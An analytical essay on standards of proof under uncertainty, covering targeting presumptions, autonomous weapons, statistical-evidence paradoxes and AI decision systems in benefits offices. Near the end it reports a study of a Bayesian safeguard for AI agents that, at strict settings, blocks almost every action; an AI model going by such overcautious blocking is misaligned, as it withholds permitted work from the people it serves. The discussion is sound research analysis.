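The law of armed conflict applies presumptions to decisions about whom and what to attack. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, provides that in case of doubt a person "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 covers objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses, schools and places of worship. When in doubt, attackers must presume that these are not being used to contribute to military action.

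The treaty does not specify how much doubt triggers the presumption. The delegates who drafted it argued about the presumption but left this point unsettled, according to *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019). Some doubt must be tolerable, since soldiers rarely have complete information. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) collects the positions that governments have since taken, along with that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes these rules.

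| Source | Position |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Even slight doubt requires the attacker to seek more information |
| France, Spain | The attacker needs "reasonable certainty" |
| Norway | The target must more likely than not be lawful |
| United Kingdom | Only "substantial doubt" protects the target |
| United States | The attacker needs an honest and genuine belief, not mere speculation |

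Many lawyers reject the ICRC's strict position as unrealistic. But under Norway's rule, the presumption decides little more than evenly balanced cases. The British rule is weaker than it looks because, under the British manual, it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops.

The United States adopted a presumption of civilian status only in its 2023 manual. Another commentary in the Lieber Institute series quotes the Pentagon's earlier concern that such a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians, partly because defenders would have less reason to keep their forces away from them. The manual rejects any fixed standard of proof, and the Department of Defense stressed that commanders could still act at "the speed of relevance" on a good-faith assessment. Corn objects that good faith normally describes a state of mind, so a commander could honestly believe something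 that no reasonable commander would. He argues that such wide discretion may cancel the presumption.

### Tiers, floors and a sliding scale

In 2012, Corn proposed borrowing the graduated American standards of proof. As Schmitt and Schauss describe the scheme, reasonable suspicion would be enough to attack apparent enemy soldiers and equipment. Attackers would need probable cause for objects that normally have a civilian use, a preponderance of the evidence for civilians who seem to be taking part in the fighting, and clear and convincing evidence for unconventional targets away from active hostilities. Soldiers could then kill an apparent enemy soldier on the same level of suspicion that lets a police officer pat down a pedestrian. This is less shocking when a uniformed army is advancing across open country than it would be in a town, and the scheme depends on that difference.

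Adil Haque, another legal scholar, sets a minimum standard of proof for every attack. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are not, and it must be reliable enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the required certainty depends on what would happen if the attacker held back. If a soldier sees three armed men who pose no immediate threat, the soldier must be reasonably convinced that they are insurgents before attacking. If the men seem about to attack a much larger group of people, a reasonable belief is enough. The required certainty rises steeply for less important targets because Haque thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person than to let a dangerous one kill.

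Schmitt and Schauss reject a single threshold. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. They write the test as an inequality:

value of the desired effect × its probability > value of the unintended harm × its probability

The probability of the desired effect is the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, times the chance that the strike kills, times how closely the death is tied to the military result. The probability of unintended harm is the chance of misidentification times the chance that the strike kills. For an attack on one person, the chance of killing is usually the same on both sides and cancels out. If the death is certain to have the intended military effect, this leaves

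p / (1 − p) > harm of killing a civilian / value of killing the target

where p is the probability that the person is a lawful target. This is Kaplan's rule for criminal verdicts, with military value in place of the cost of a wrongful acquittal.

If the two values are equal, the attack is lawful above 50%, and the presumption of civilian status again only breaks ties. If killing an insurgent commander counts for nine times as much as the civilian life at risk, the threshold falls to 10%, which would allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian. Schmitt and Schauss would presumably resist that result. They warn against applying the formula mechanically, say that nobody can put precise numbers on these values, and note general agreement that speculation cannot justify an attack. But unlike Haque's proposal, the inequality itself sets no minimum probability. Their approach fits the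 way governments describe the decision, as a judgment that depends on context, but it gives civilians the least protection when attackers most want to fire.

### Autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it compares sensor readings with a stored target profile to select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (March 2026 version) argues that no such profile can contain the judgment that the rule on doubt requires. Whether there are "sufficient indicators" to warrant an attack depends on context and intention. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps their protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy temporarily loses it. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it.

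The ICRC therefore wants people to assess the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate the weapon. It recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the rest to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars.

Sari replies that the presumption prescribes what must happen when the information falls short, not who or what must apply it. A machine that holds fire whenever its confidence in a match is below a set level therefore applies the presumption. Whether that level is high enough is a question about the programming. Sari also finds a gap in the ICRC's argument. The law requires attackers to verify the specific object they are about to strike, but at activation there is no specific object yet. So either no autonomous weapon can be lawful, which neither the ICRC nor most states believe, or a machine may do part of the verifying.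 People must still take part in verifying the target when they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal.

Sari's argument seems right about who may apply the rule, but it makes choosing a confidence level harder. Sari also calls the search for a fixed threshold "misconceived", because the certainty required varies with the military advantage and the risk of a mistake. A weapon launched with one confidence level may meet circumstances that require another. The operator could set the level for the worst case or, much as the ICRC recommends, restrict where and for how long the weapon operates.

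Confidence in a match also differs from the probability that the target is lawful. In the Lieber Institute's *Future of Warfare and Law Series* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that recognises 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for one. If it meets equal numbers of each, about 9% of its attacks hit buses. If it meets ten buses for every armoured vehicle, about half do. Trumbull suggests flying it at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools. Keeping away from schools changes the base rate, which a higher confidence setting would not do.

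### When a machine records the doubt

*AI, Brain Death Detection, and Islamic Law* (Ahmad, 2026) applies Islamic law's scale of certainty to software that looks for signs of consciousness in brain-injured patients. The highest grade is *yaqīn*, knowledge that admits no doubt. Below it come dominant probability, which is enough for most legal purposes, then doubt, which blocks action, and then conjecture, which has no legal effect. Ahmad's discussion covers only Sunni law.

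Under a legal maxim, doubt does not remove certainty. The law therefore presumes that a patient is alive until equally certain evidence shows that the patient has died. Under a principle of precaution, when nobody can resolve a doubt about a life, the more protective conclusion must prevail.

Ahmad imagines a system that examines a patient during a brain-death evaluation. It reports an 87% probability that the brain has irreversibly lost its integrative function, and a 13% probability of residual activity consistent with minimal consciousness. A doctor who felt vaguely uncertain might have resolved the doubt through professional judgment, together with the patient's guardian. Ahmad argues that once the 13% is recorded, the hospital may have to justify not taking the protective course, and there is no existing doctrine for doing so. A cut-off would not solve the problem, because turning a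 probability into a yes or no does not produce the certainty the law requires.

If a duty arises only from recorded doubt, hospitals have an incentive to buy software that reports a bare "yes" instead of a percentage, even though the patient's condition is the same either way. Applying the same duty to a doctor's unrecorded doubt would be more consistent but much harder to enforce.

Muslim jurists also disagree about whether brain death is death, and a calibrated percentage cannot settle that disagreement. The protective course can harm other people. Ahmad notes that it conflicts with the public interest in organs for transplant, and that necessity can sometimes relax the standard of evidence.

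### Who is harmed by waiting

When there is doubt, the protective default is not to act, whether in a criminal trial, on a battlefield or at the bedside of a patient who may be dying. The delay may still harm others, such as soldiers whom an unidentified fighter later attacks or a patient waiting for a liver. But the law gives priority to the person whom the action would harm directly, and often irreversibly.

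An applicant for disability benefits needs the office to act, so an instruction to do nothing when in doubt is a presumption against her. The same instruction protects an existing recipient if her payments continue automatically, but harms her if they stop until someone renews them. Developers who publish rules for how an AI system should behave when it is unsure face the same problem, because the cautious choice may be to act in one case and to do nothing in a similar one.

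The default during a review can have a different threshold from the final decision. The new applicant had a 70% chance of qualifying, but needed 80% for a final award. Suppose a caseworker will take a month to review her file. Paying her for that month carries a 30% chance of a wrongful payment, and not paying her carries a 70% chance of leaving an entitled person without income. The office should pay her while she waits, unless it considers a month of wrongful payment more than 2.3 times as bad as a month of wrongful refusal.

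## Objections to treating proof as a probability threshold

The office justifies paying an applicant while she waits by using a probability and comparing two harms. Many legal scholars and philosophers think proof cannot work like this. Ross uses the term anti-probabilism for their view that nobody can prove something just by showing that it is very likely. If they are right, an AI system could be well calibrated, use a sensible error-cost ratio, and still be wrong to deny someone's claim on the basis of a 95% probability.

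### Numbers that crowd out other evidence

Tribe worried in 1971 that people give mathematical arguments too much weight, partly because they cannot follow them. One of his examples is the 1899 trial of Alfred Dreyfus, a French army captain. Prosecution witnesses used calculations about the lengths and positions of letters to argue that Dreyfus had written an incriminating document in disguised handwriting. Lawyers on both sides said they had not understood any of it, and the judges convicted him. Experts later found that the calculations were nonsense.

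In *People v. Collins* (1968), a witness to a robbery saw a blonde woman with a ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The prosecutor made up a probability for each of six such features, multiplied them, and told the jury there was one chance in 12 million that the couple on trial were innocent. Multiplying them is valid only if the features are independent, but many men with beards also have moustaches. Even if the figure had been right, the prosecutor made the same mistake as in the blood-match example. Among 24 million couples, about two would fit the description, so the couple on trial would be about 50% likely to be guilty. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

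A better mathematician would have avoided those mistakes, but Tribe also found a mistake in the work of two experts, the legal scholar Finkelstein and the statistician Fairley. They imagined a man on trial for stabbing his girlfriend with a knife that bears a palm print like his, of a type found in one person in a thousand. By their calculation, a juror who thought him 25% likely to be the killer before hearing about the print should afterwards be 99.7% sure. Tribe pointed out that they had not allowed for the possibility that someone had framed him, or that a killer might wear gloves or wipe the handle. If there is a 10% chance of a frame-up and a 10% chance that the real killer would leave no matching print, the probability of guilt falls to 75%. Tribe described the general problem as "If you can't count it, it doesn't exist," and thought Finkelstein and Fairley had left these possibilities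 out because they were awkward to put into the formula.

The obvious reply is that Tribe used the same formula to expose the omission. Tribe accepts this in a footnote and says he objects to the formal use of mathematics at trial, where a lay jury has little time to find what is missing. A professional body with enough skill and time might do better. The developers of a benefits system could be such a body, but a caseworker with forty files to review before Friday is in much the same position as a juror. Suppose the system shows her a 97% probability that a claimant does not qualify, but nobody has allowed for records filed under the wrong name. If that happens in 5% of files, and 30% of those claimants do not qualify, the probability is really about 94%. If the threshold is 95%, the omission changes the outcome. The screen should therefore list what the estimate leaves out next to the number.

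Tribe also opposed putting a number on reasonable doubt, because a society that did so would be announcing how many wrongful convictions it is willing to accept. A Swedish court once came close to doing this in a parking case. An officer had noted the positions of the air valves on two of a car's tyres and found them unchanged when he returned. The driver said he had driven away and come back. The court put the chance of both valves stopping in the same positions again at 1 in 144, which it thought left a reasonable doubt, but added that matching valves on all four tyres, at 1 in 20,736, would have been proof.

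But courts that convict on anything less than certainty will convict some innocent people whether or not they publish a figure. Ross gives a similar answer to people who find it arbitrary to punish someone at 95% but not at 94%. Verbal standards have sharp cut-offs too, since a small difference in the evidence can turn an unreasonable doubt into a reasonable one. Tribe's worry may still have some merit in a criminal trial, where people need to believe that the court is sure. It is a poor reason for a benefits office to withhold its threshold from claimants, because the office's software already contains the number.

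### Blue buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

Philosophers have spent more time on three imaginary cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Tribe, Jonathan Cohen and Charles Nesson.

In Blue Bus, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman and nobody else sees it. The Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses in town, so one of its buses probably hit her. In Gatecrasher, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and they sue a spectator who is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. In Prisoner, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty.

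Most people would not find against the bus company, the spectator or the prisoner. Yet many would convict the prisoner if a witness claimed to have seen him hit the guard, even though witnesses to violent events are often less than 99% reliable. A probability threshold cannot explain this preference.

One popular explanation is that evidence should be *sensitive* to the truth. If this prisoner had stayed out of the attack, the statistics would have been almost the same, but a witness would probably not have named him. Other philosophers say that a court should convict only if it *knows* that the defendant is guilty. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of ten million can be almost certain of losing but, on this view, does not know it until the draw. Ross objects that both requirements are too strict. A careful court with excellent but misleading evidence can reasonably convict an innocent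 person, even though its false belief in the person's guilt is neither knowledge nor sensitive to the truth. Defenders can reply that a court's methods need only tend to produce knowledge or sensitive beliefs, but they must then say how strong the tendency must be.

The philosopher Martin Smith avoids this problem by asking whether a mistake would need a special explanation. If a red bus hit the woman, there is nothing to explain, because a fifth of the buses are red. If a witness swore that the bus was blue but it was red, people would want to know whether the witness had lied or the light was bad. Smith calls this kind of support *normic*, and a false belief can have it. But witnesses' mistakes become less surprising as psychologists learn how often they happen, and an AI system with a measured error rate has this problem from the start. If a classifier is known to be wrong 1% of the time,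 its mistakes need no special explanation, so Smith's test might rule out acting on even a very accurate one.

Ross has a variation on Blue Bus that makes all these explanations less convincing. The Blue Company runs 75% of the buses on the route and the Red Company runs the rest. Investigators find tyre marks that fit 90% of the blue buses and 5% of the red ones, and a hubcap of a kind found on 96% of the blue buses and 2% of the red ones. If the two clues are independent within each fleet, the odds that the bus was blue are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. All the evidence is still statistical, but it would be strange to deny the injured person compensation.

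David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher think incentives matter more than knowledge. If the rodeo's organisers can win just by showing that most spectators didn't pay, a spectator who pays is as likely to lose in court as one who doesn't, and so has less reason to pay. Ross doubts that such cases are common enough to change behaviour. Ross may be right about courts, but an office can apply the same score to every file, and claimants may soon learn that honest answers make no difference.

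Another explanation is that the choice of group is arbitrary. The spectator belongs to the people at the rodeo, but also to other groups, such as people who have never trespassed before. This problem arose in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom officers caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin. At sentencing, the prosecution wanted to know how much he had carried on seven earlier trips. Its expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers and was 99% sure that the total was at least 2,090 grams. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, but nobody based an estimate on that group.

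Critics of this explanation point out that witnesses also belong to many groups, such as people who give detailed descriptions and people who seem nervous. Statistical relevance can rule out the toll collectors, but it cannot show whether it is fair to judge someone by nationality, so Christian Dahlman proposes asking separately whether using a group puts its members at an unfair disadvantage.

Revisionists reply that the intuition is a bias. They argue that eyewitnesses are often wrong and that refusing good statistics makes courts less accurate. Courts already accept some statistical evidence. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect by searching a DNA database and may have little other evidence. The expert can only report how improbable a chance match is, and some American appeals courts have held that such evidence can be enough to convict.

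Refusing to accept statistical evidence can also be unjust to victims. Ross describes workers who became ill after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. None could show which employer's fibres had caused the disease, and British courts let them recover damages using statistics about exposure and risk. Even Tribe, who introduced the Blue Bus example, would let a plaintiff win on statistics if the statistics make the claim probable enough, the defendant has no believable answer, and there is a good reason for the lack of individual evidence.

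The revisionists seem right that no clear line separates statistical evidence from other evidence, but that does not make every use of statistical evidence fair. If a headcount is enough to sue one spectator, it is enough to sue all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

### Acting against someone who resembles a group

Suppose the benefits system gives a claimant a score of 85% because 85% of past claimants of her age, with her diagnosis and from her neighbourhood, did not qualify. It has not used her doctor's report on how well she can walk or concentrate. The score may be perfectly calibrated, but it would be the same if she were much more ill.

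The office can test for this by copying some files, changing the medical facts that determine whether the person qualifies, and checking whether the scores change. If they do not, raising the threshold will reduce the number of wrongful denials but will not solve the problem, because people who qualify will still have no way to show it. This point in favor of sensitivity seems right even if sensitivity is too strict a condition for every verdict.

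A court has to rule on the prisoner with the evidence it has, but the office can ask the claimant for a report. A group statistic is a much better reason to ask for evidence than to stop someone's income, just as reasonable suspicion allows a brief stop but not a conviction. But if the office questions only people from one neighbourhood, those people will have more forms to fill in and more deadlines they could miss, and the office will find fewer of the errors in everyone else's files.

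A ban on relying on statistics alone should not apply to complaints about the system. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court considered a study suggesting that Georgia imposed the death penalty more often when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld Warren McCleskey's death sentence because he had not shown that anyone discriminated in his own case. A claimant who suspects that software treats her neighbourhood unfairly will have the same difficulty, since one file can hardly reveal a pattern. If she needs individual proof and the office does not, the rule protects the office when it should protect her.

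### When every part is probably true

A patient who sues a surgeon has to prove, among other things, that the surgeon was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Suppose the judge thinks each is 70% likely. Each is more likely than not, but if they are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. Cohen used this problem in 1977 to argue that legal proof does not follow the rules of probability, because courts seem to accept that proving each element proves the whole claim.

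| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Careless, and it caused the injury | 0.49 |
| Careless, but it did not cause the injury | 0.21 |
| Not careless, but the treatment caused the injury | 0.21 |
| Neither | 0.09 |

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, replies that the law requires each element to meet the standard and that courts need not calculate the joint probability. On this view the rule is a policy choice, which probability theory cannot explain, just as it cannot explain why the target in blackjack is 21. Lazic also argues that the paradox disappears if the judge compares odds. The odds on each element are 0.7 to 0.3, and multiplying the odds for the two elements gives about 5.4 to 1 in the patient's favour.

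That calculation helps the patient less than it seems to. The 5.4 is 0.49 divided by 0.09, so it compares only the first and last rows of the table. It leaves out the 42% chance that exactly one element is true, in which case the surgeon owes nothing. Edward Cheng's earlier solution includes the middle rows but compares the patient's claim with each alternative separately, and 0.49 is larger than each of them. Rafal Urbaniak objects that the alternatives add up to 0.51. This seems right, because the surgeon should win under any of them and should not have to pick one.

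Philip Dawid suggests measuring how much the evidence supports a claim instead of how probable the claim is. If a claim has two independent elements that each start at 50%, evidence that raises both to 70% raises the probability of the whole claim from 25% to 49%. The evidence supports the claim substantially, even though the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

Others would have the judge assess the whole claim at once. This often helps the patient, because the elements of a real case are rarely independent. If the alleged carelessness usually causes this injury, causation might be 90% likely given carelessness, and the whole claim would be 63% likely. But a claim can still fall short of the threshold even when each of its elements passes.

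If a threshold is based on the costs of error, it should apply to the whole claim, because wrongly paying damages costs a defendant the same whichever element was false. Requiring each element to pass separately, however, lets the losing party find out why they lost. Suppose a disability benefit has five conditions and the system is 85% sure that a claimant meets each one. If the conditions are independent, she is only 44% likely to meet all five. An office that refused her because of the 44% figure could not name a condition she probably fails, so she would not know what to dispute in an appeal. Sending her file to a caseworker would be better.

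The arithmetic matters even more for an AI agent on a long task. If each of 20 steps is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole task has only a 36% chance of being error-free. That figure could be as high as 95% if the steps tend to fail together, or as low as zero if the errors never overlap. To guarantee 95% without knowing how the errors are related, the developer would have to keep the steps' error rates to a total of 5%, which means 99.75% confidence at each step. Checking the finished work before the agent does anything irreversible will usually take less effort.

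### Comparing explanations

Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that judges and jurors compare the explanations the two sides offer, rather than assigning probabilities to the elements of a case. Their theory is called relative plausibility. If a lender sues over an unpaid loan of $500 and the borrower says the money never arrived, the judge asks which account better explains the evidence. A good explanation is coherent, covers most of the evidence, and requires few unlikely assumptions. In a criminal trial, the jury should convict only if the prosecution has a plausible explanation and no plausible explanation is consistent with innocence. If there is a plausible explanation consistent with innocence, the jury should acquit, even if it finds the prosecution's account more plausible.

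This is a more realistic picture of a trial than a juror multiplying 0.7 by 0.7. But it sets no standard for how good an explanation has to be to count as plausible. Critics such as the evidence scholar Dale Nance think that the word "plausible" only renames the problem of deciding which doubts are reasonable.

Lazic, writing in April 2026, thinks the two sides are answering different questions. Lazic borrows the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the task a system performs and the method it uses. Putting numbers in order is a task, for example, and a particular sorting procedure is one way to do it. On this account, Allen and Pardo describe the task of legal proof, and probability theory supplies a method. Lazic relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any numerical measure of plausibility that meets a few consistency requirements must follow the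 rules of probability. The relative plausibility of two explanations is then the ratio of their probabilities.

Lazic makes a good case that people can reason about explanations without contradicting probability theory. But comparing explanations and applying a probability threshold can give different verdicts when both sides' explanations might be false. Suppose the lender's story has a probability of 40%, the borrower's has 20%, and there is a 40% probability that something else happened, such as a bank sending the money to the wrong account. The lender's story is twice as probable as the borrower's, but it is still probably false. Lazic allows comparisons that leave out such possibilities, but a threshold based on how bad each kind of error is requires the probability that the claim is true. A language model that has to choose between the two stories could report 67% confidence in the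 lender's, when the right figure is 40%. Developers who ask a model to compare explanations should at least let it answer "neither".

Biedermann, Caruso and Kotsoglou, in *Decision Theory, Relative Plausibility and the Criminal Standard of Proof*, try to connect the theories by treating a judgment of plausibility as a decision. A juror can decide that the prosecution has no plausible account, that both sides have one, or that only the prosecution does. Only the third decision leads to a conviction, so each decision has the same expected loss as the verdict it leads to. In their example, a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so Kaplan's threshold of about 91% applies. If the prosecution's account is 30% likely, the juror should not decide that it is the only plausible one.

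This answers Nance's question about how strong a doubt must be, but it changes what "plausible" means. A defence story with a 15% probability would count as plausible when a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but implausible when it is only twice as bad. People do not ordinarily think a story becomes more believable because the defendant faces a longer sentence. As with the presumption of innocence, it seems clearer to change the threshold and not the belief. Biedermann and colleagues argue persuasively that a verdict is a decision under uncertainty, which can be true even if jurors think only in stories.

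An office could use both approaches. Before the benefits system denies a claim, it could produce the best explanation under which the claimant qualifies, such as that her records stop in March because she moved to another clinic. A caseworker can check this by ringing the clinic, which is easier than checking a probability of 85%. But a language model can invent an innocent explanation for almost anything, so someone still has to judge how likely the explanation is before letting it block a decision.

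### Standards without numbers

Some computer scientists have built standards of proof that a machine can apply without using probabilities. In *Annotated Defeasible Logic*, Governatori and Maher (2017) use defeasible logic, in which rules hold unless something overrides them. They build on a 2009 proposal by Thomas Gordon and Douglas Walton, who encoded legal standards as ways of weighing arguments for and against a claim. In 2011 Governatori showed how to represent those standards in defeasible logic, each as a stricter or looser way of drawing conclusions.

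In one example, a strong man injures a weaker one and claims self-defense. Under one rule, a threat justifies the injury, but under another, a much stronger person has no justification. If nobody can tell whether the threat was real, there is a credible but not conclusive argument that he acted without justification. That is enough to make him liable in a civil case, but a criminal court needs a conclusive argument, so it cannot hold him liable. The program reaches two results from the same evidence because each rule specifies how firmly its conditions must be established.

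In Governatori and Maher's second example, two equally reliable sources disagree about whether a defendant was responsible for a crime. The law presumes that he is not guilty and compensates people who are found innocent after a wrongful accusation. Under an ambiguity blocking logic, his responsibility counts as unproved and the conflict doesn't affect later conclusions. He is found not guilty and receives compensation, although nobody has shown that he is innocent. Under an ambiguity propagating logic, the conflict carries over to every conclusion that depends on it, so neither his guilt nor his compensation can be decided. Governatori and Maher's system can use ambiguity propagation for the question of innocence and ambiguity blocking for compensation. He is then refused compensation because he has not proved his innocence beyond a reasonable doubt.

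This approach has advantages for a benefits office. A rule for stopping payments could require a conclusive argument, while a rule for requesting documents could require only a credible one. If two medical reports conflict, the program can escalate the file and show the caseworker both the conflict and the rule it blocks, which a score of 85% would not reveal.

Someone still has to decide which of the program's rules and sources are stronger. The logic records whether one rule beats another but not by how much, so it cannot easily represent a report that is slightly more reliable than its rival, or many weak clues that together make a strong case, like the tyre marks and the hubcap. The program also requires facts, and in a benefits office many of these come from software that reads letters and forms. If that software is 90% sure that a scanned letter says "unable to work" rather than "able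 to work", the office has to decide whether 90% is enough to enter it as a fact.

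## When the evidence is too thin to decide

Often a fact that the rules require is missing from the file because nobody asked for it or the person who knows has not replied. This is different from having unclear evidence, such as a scanned letter that may say "unable to work". The system can still report a probability when a fact is missing, and the figure may be the same as it would be after a full investigation.

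Suppose the office also handles unemployment claims. Someone who quits a job usually gets nothing, but may qualify if the employer had cut their pay unreasonably. The system estimates that two claimants who quit are each 90% likely not to qualify. In the first file, a caseworker has collected payroll records, a resignation letter and both sides' accounts, some of which conflict. The second file contains only the claimant's form, on which she wrote that she left "over pay". Of past claimants who wrote something similar, 90% did not qualify. Her employer has not answered the office's questions.

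If the system is well calibrated, it will be wrong about equally often in both kinds of file. But the second estimate could easily change. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the employer will confirm a large pay cut. That would lower the probability that she does not qualify to 36%, and any other answer would raise it to 96%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 90%, because today's estimate already allows for both. In the first file, no single letter is likely to make that much difference.

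### Weight and completeness

The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this difference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In *Reasonable doubt and reasonable priors*, Abrams summarises it as a contrast between the balance of the evidence, which the probability reflects, and its weight, which concerns how resilient the evidence is. Another payroll record might raise or lower the probability, but it would add weight either way.

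Dale Nance proposed a similar idea as a legal requirement in 2016. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a court should have reasonably complete evidence before it decides, meaning whatever a conscientious investigation could be expected to produce. The second file fails this test because any conscientious investigator would want the employer's account, and it would fail even if the system's estimate were 97%. But if the employer had gone bankrupt and shredded its records, no further evidence could be expected, and the office would have to decide the claim using the burden of proof.

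Some defenders of probability thresholds reply that a court can lower the probability when the evidence is one-sided or incomplete. This makes sense if the gap is suspicious. An employer who says it fired someone for theft but refuses to hand over the security footage has probably weakened its case. In the second file, the employer may be silent only because the office's letter is still in someone's in-tray. As with the presumption of innocence, it seems better to leave the estimate alone and record separately that the employer's account is missing.

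Another reply is that probability theory can explain why completeness matters. The calculation used to value a medical report also works here. If a wrongful denial is five times as bad as a wrongful payment, denying the second claim now has an expected loss of 0.5. Waiting for the employer's answer reduces this to about 0.22, so the answer is worth up to 0.28 units. Another letter in the first file would be worth little or nothing.

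This is probably the right way to decide how hard to look for most evidence. But it only works if someone knows what the missing evidence might show and how often. An office that has rarely pressed employers for answers won't have those figures. A system trained on the office's past decisions will also have learned from cases decided without those answers, so it may report a probability of 90% when the true probability is much lower.

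Jonathan Cohen raised a related puzzle about weak evidence. Suppose someone has heard a rumour that a defendant spent the night of the crime in a bar, as his alibi claims. If the defendant is still only 10% likely to have been there, he is 90% likely to have been somewhere else, yet it would be odd to call the rumour strong evidence against his alibi. The encyclopedia's answer is to look at the likelihood ratio, which is barely above one. The rumour slightly supports the alibi, and the 90% comes almost entirely from what people believed before they heard it.

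The same may be true of the second claimant. If 88% of all claimants who quit do not qualify, her form has changed the estimate by only two percentage points. A caseworker who saw both figures would realise how little information the file contains about her.

### Doubt from another starting point

When the evidence is thin, an estimate depends heavily on its starting point, so it matters whether a reasonable person could have started somewhere else. Abrams makes this the test of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A juror should consider her own degrees of belief, or credences, along with those she does not share but regards as reasonable, and convict only if guilt holds on all of them.

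Suppose a laptop disappears from a locked office. One juror knows that only the defendant and one other person had keys, so she starts at a 50% probability of guilt. The evidence against the defendant has a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises her odds to 20 to 1, or 95%. Another juror thinks that three colleagues could easily have borrowed a key, so he starts at 20%, and the same evidence raises his odds to 5 to 1, or 83%.

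If the threshold is 90%, the first juror would convict under an ordinary probability rule. On Abrams's account, she should acquit unless she thinks it unreasonable to start at 20%. If another clue doubled the likelihood ratio to 40, the second juror would reach 91%, and both jurors would then be above the threshold.

The word "reasonable" is essential because some starting point will always leave room for doubt. A juror who initially put the chance of guilt at one in a million would still think the defendant almost certainly innocent. Abrams accepts that such a juror could be consistent, but a court that had to satisfy every such juror could never convict anyone. In Abrams's example, the case depends on a doctor's testimony. Doubt about the defendant's guilt is reasonable if someone with slightly less trust in doctors would have it, but the court can convict if only a believer in some conspiracy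 theory would.

This also accommodates the presumption of innocence without distorting anyone's estimate. A suspicious juror can keep her own initial estimate of the probability of guilt, provided she also checks what result she would reach from a lower one.

One difficulty is that the test raises the threshold. The evidence needs a likelihood ratio of 36 to bring the second juror to 90%, and by then the first juror is 97% sure. If the court chose 90% because it thought a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the first juror must now act as if it were 36 times as bad. Abrams could fairly reply that how much worse one error is than the other does not settle whose probability to use. But the result then depends heavily on which starting points count as reasonable. Abrams largely leaves this to each juror, so two jurors who are both 95% sure could still disagree about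 whether the prosecution has proved its case.

Abrams suggests that jurors work backwards in practice, asking what they would have to assume to doubt the defendant's guilt and whether that assumption would be unreasonable. In the laptop case, a juror would have to start with a probability of guilt below 31%.

Software can do this easily. For the second claimant, the estimate drops below the 83% threshold if the system starts below about 80% instead of at 88%. If her employer had recently announced pay cuts, a caseworker could well think 80% was too high for people who quit that company, and would then have a specific reason to chase the employer's reply.

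### Bounds across plausible theories

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a similar safeguard for AI agents. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories about the world, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of how likely an action is to cause harm, the result may be lower than the true probability. Using the highest estimate avoids this, because one of the estimates is correct and the highest is at least as high.

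In practice some theories are more plausible than others, so the method ranks them by their probability given the data. It keeps a theory only if its probability is at least some fraction, α, of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest estimate among the theories it keeps becomes the bound on harm. An invented example shows how much depends on α:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
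|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1% |
| Second | 30% | 2% |
| Third | 10% | 40% |

The average chance of harm is about 5%. If α is 0.05, all three theories remain and the bound is 40%. If α is 0.2, the third theory drops out and the bound falls to 2%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds at all times with a chosen level of confidence, provided that α is small enough. For 95% confidence, α must be less than 5% of the true theory's probability before any data came in. If the three theories started out equally probable, α would have to be below about 0.017, so the third theory would stay in. The proof also requires the true theory to be among the candidates from the start.

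The paper tests the method on a simple simulated agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions to earn rewards, where any single reward above a limit counts as an explosion. Over 10,000 runs, a very small α made the safeguard block almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. An α close to 1 blocked few actions and led to frequent explosions. Values in the middle did about as well as a plain average over the theories. Because the agent began with 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005, and the agent would probably do very little at that level. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem.

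Like Abrams's juror, this safeguard requires a conclusion to hold even on the least favourable view in a set. The main difference is that data can remove a theory from the safeguard's set by making it improbable, whereas the juror must keep a starting point she thinks is wrong for as long as she finds it reasonable.

A large gap between the average and the bound can also show that the data have not yet ruled out a dangerous possibility, as the gap between 5% and 40% does in the example. The agent or its operators could then look for evidence that would separate the third theory from the other two, as well as blocking the action.

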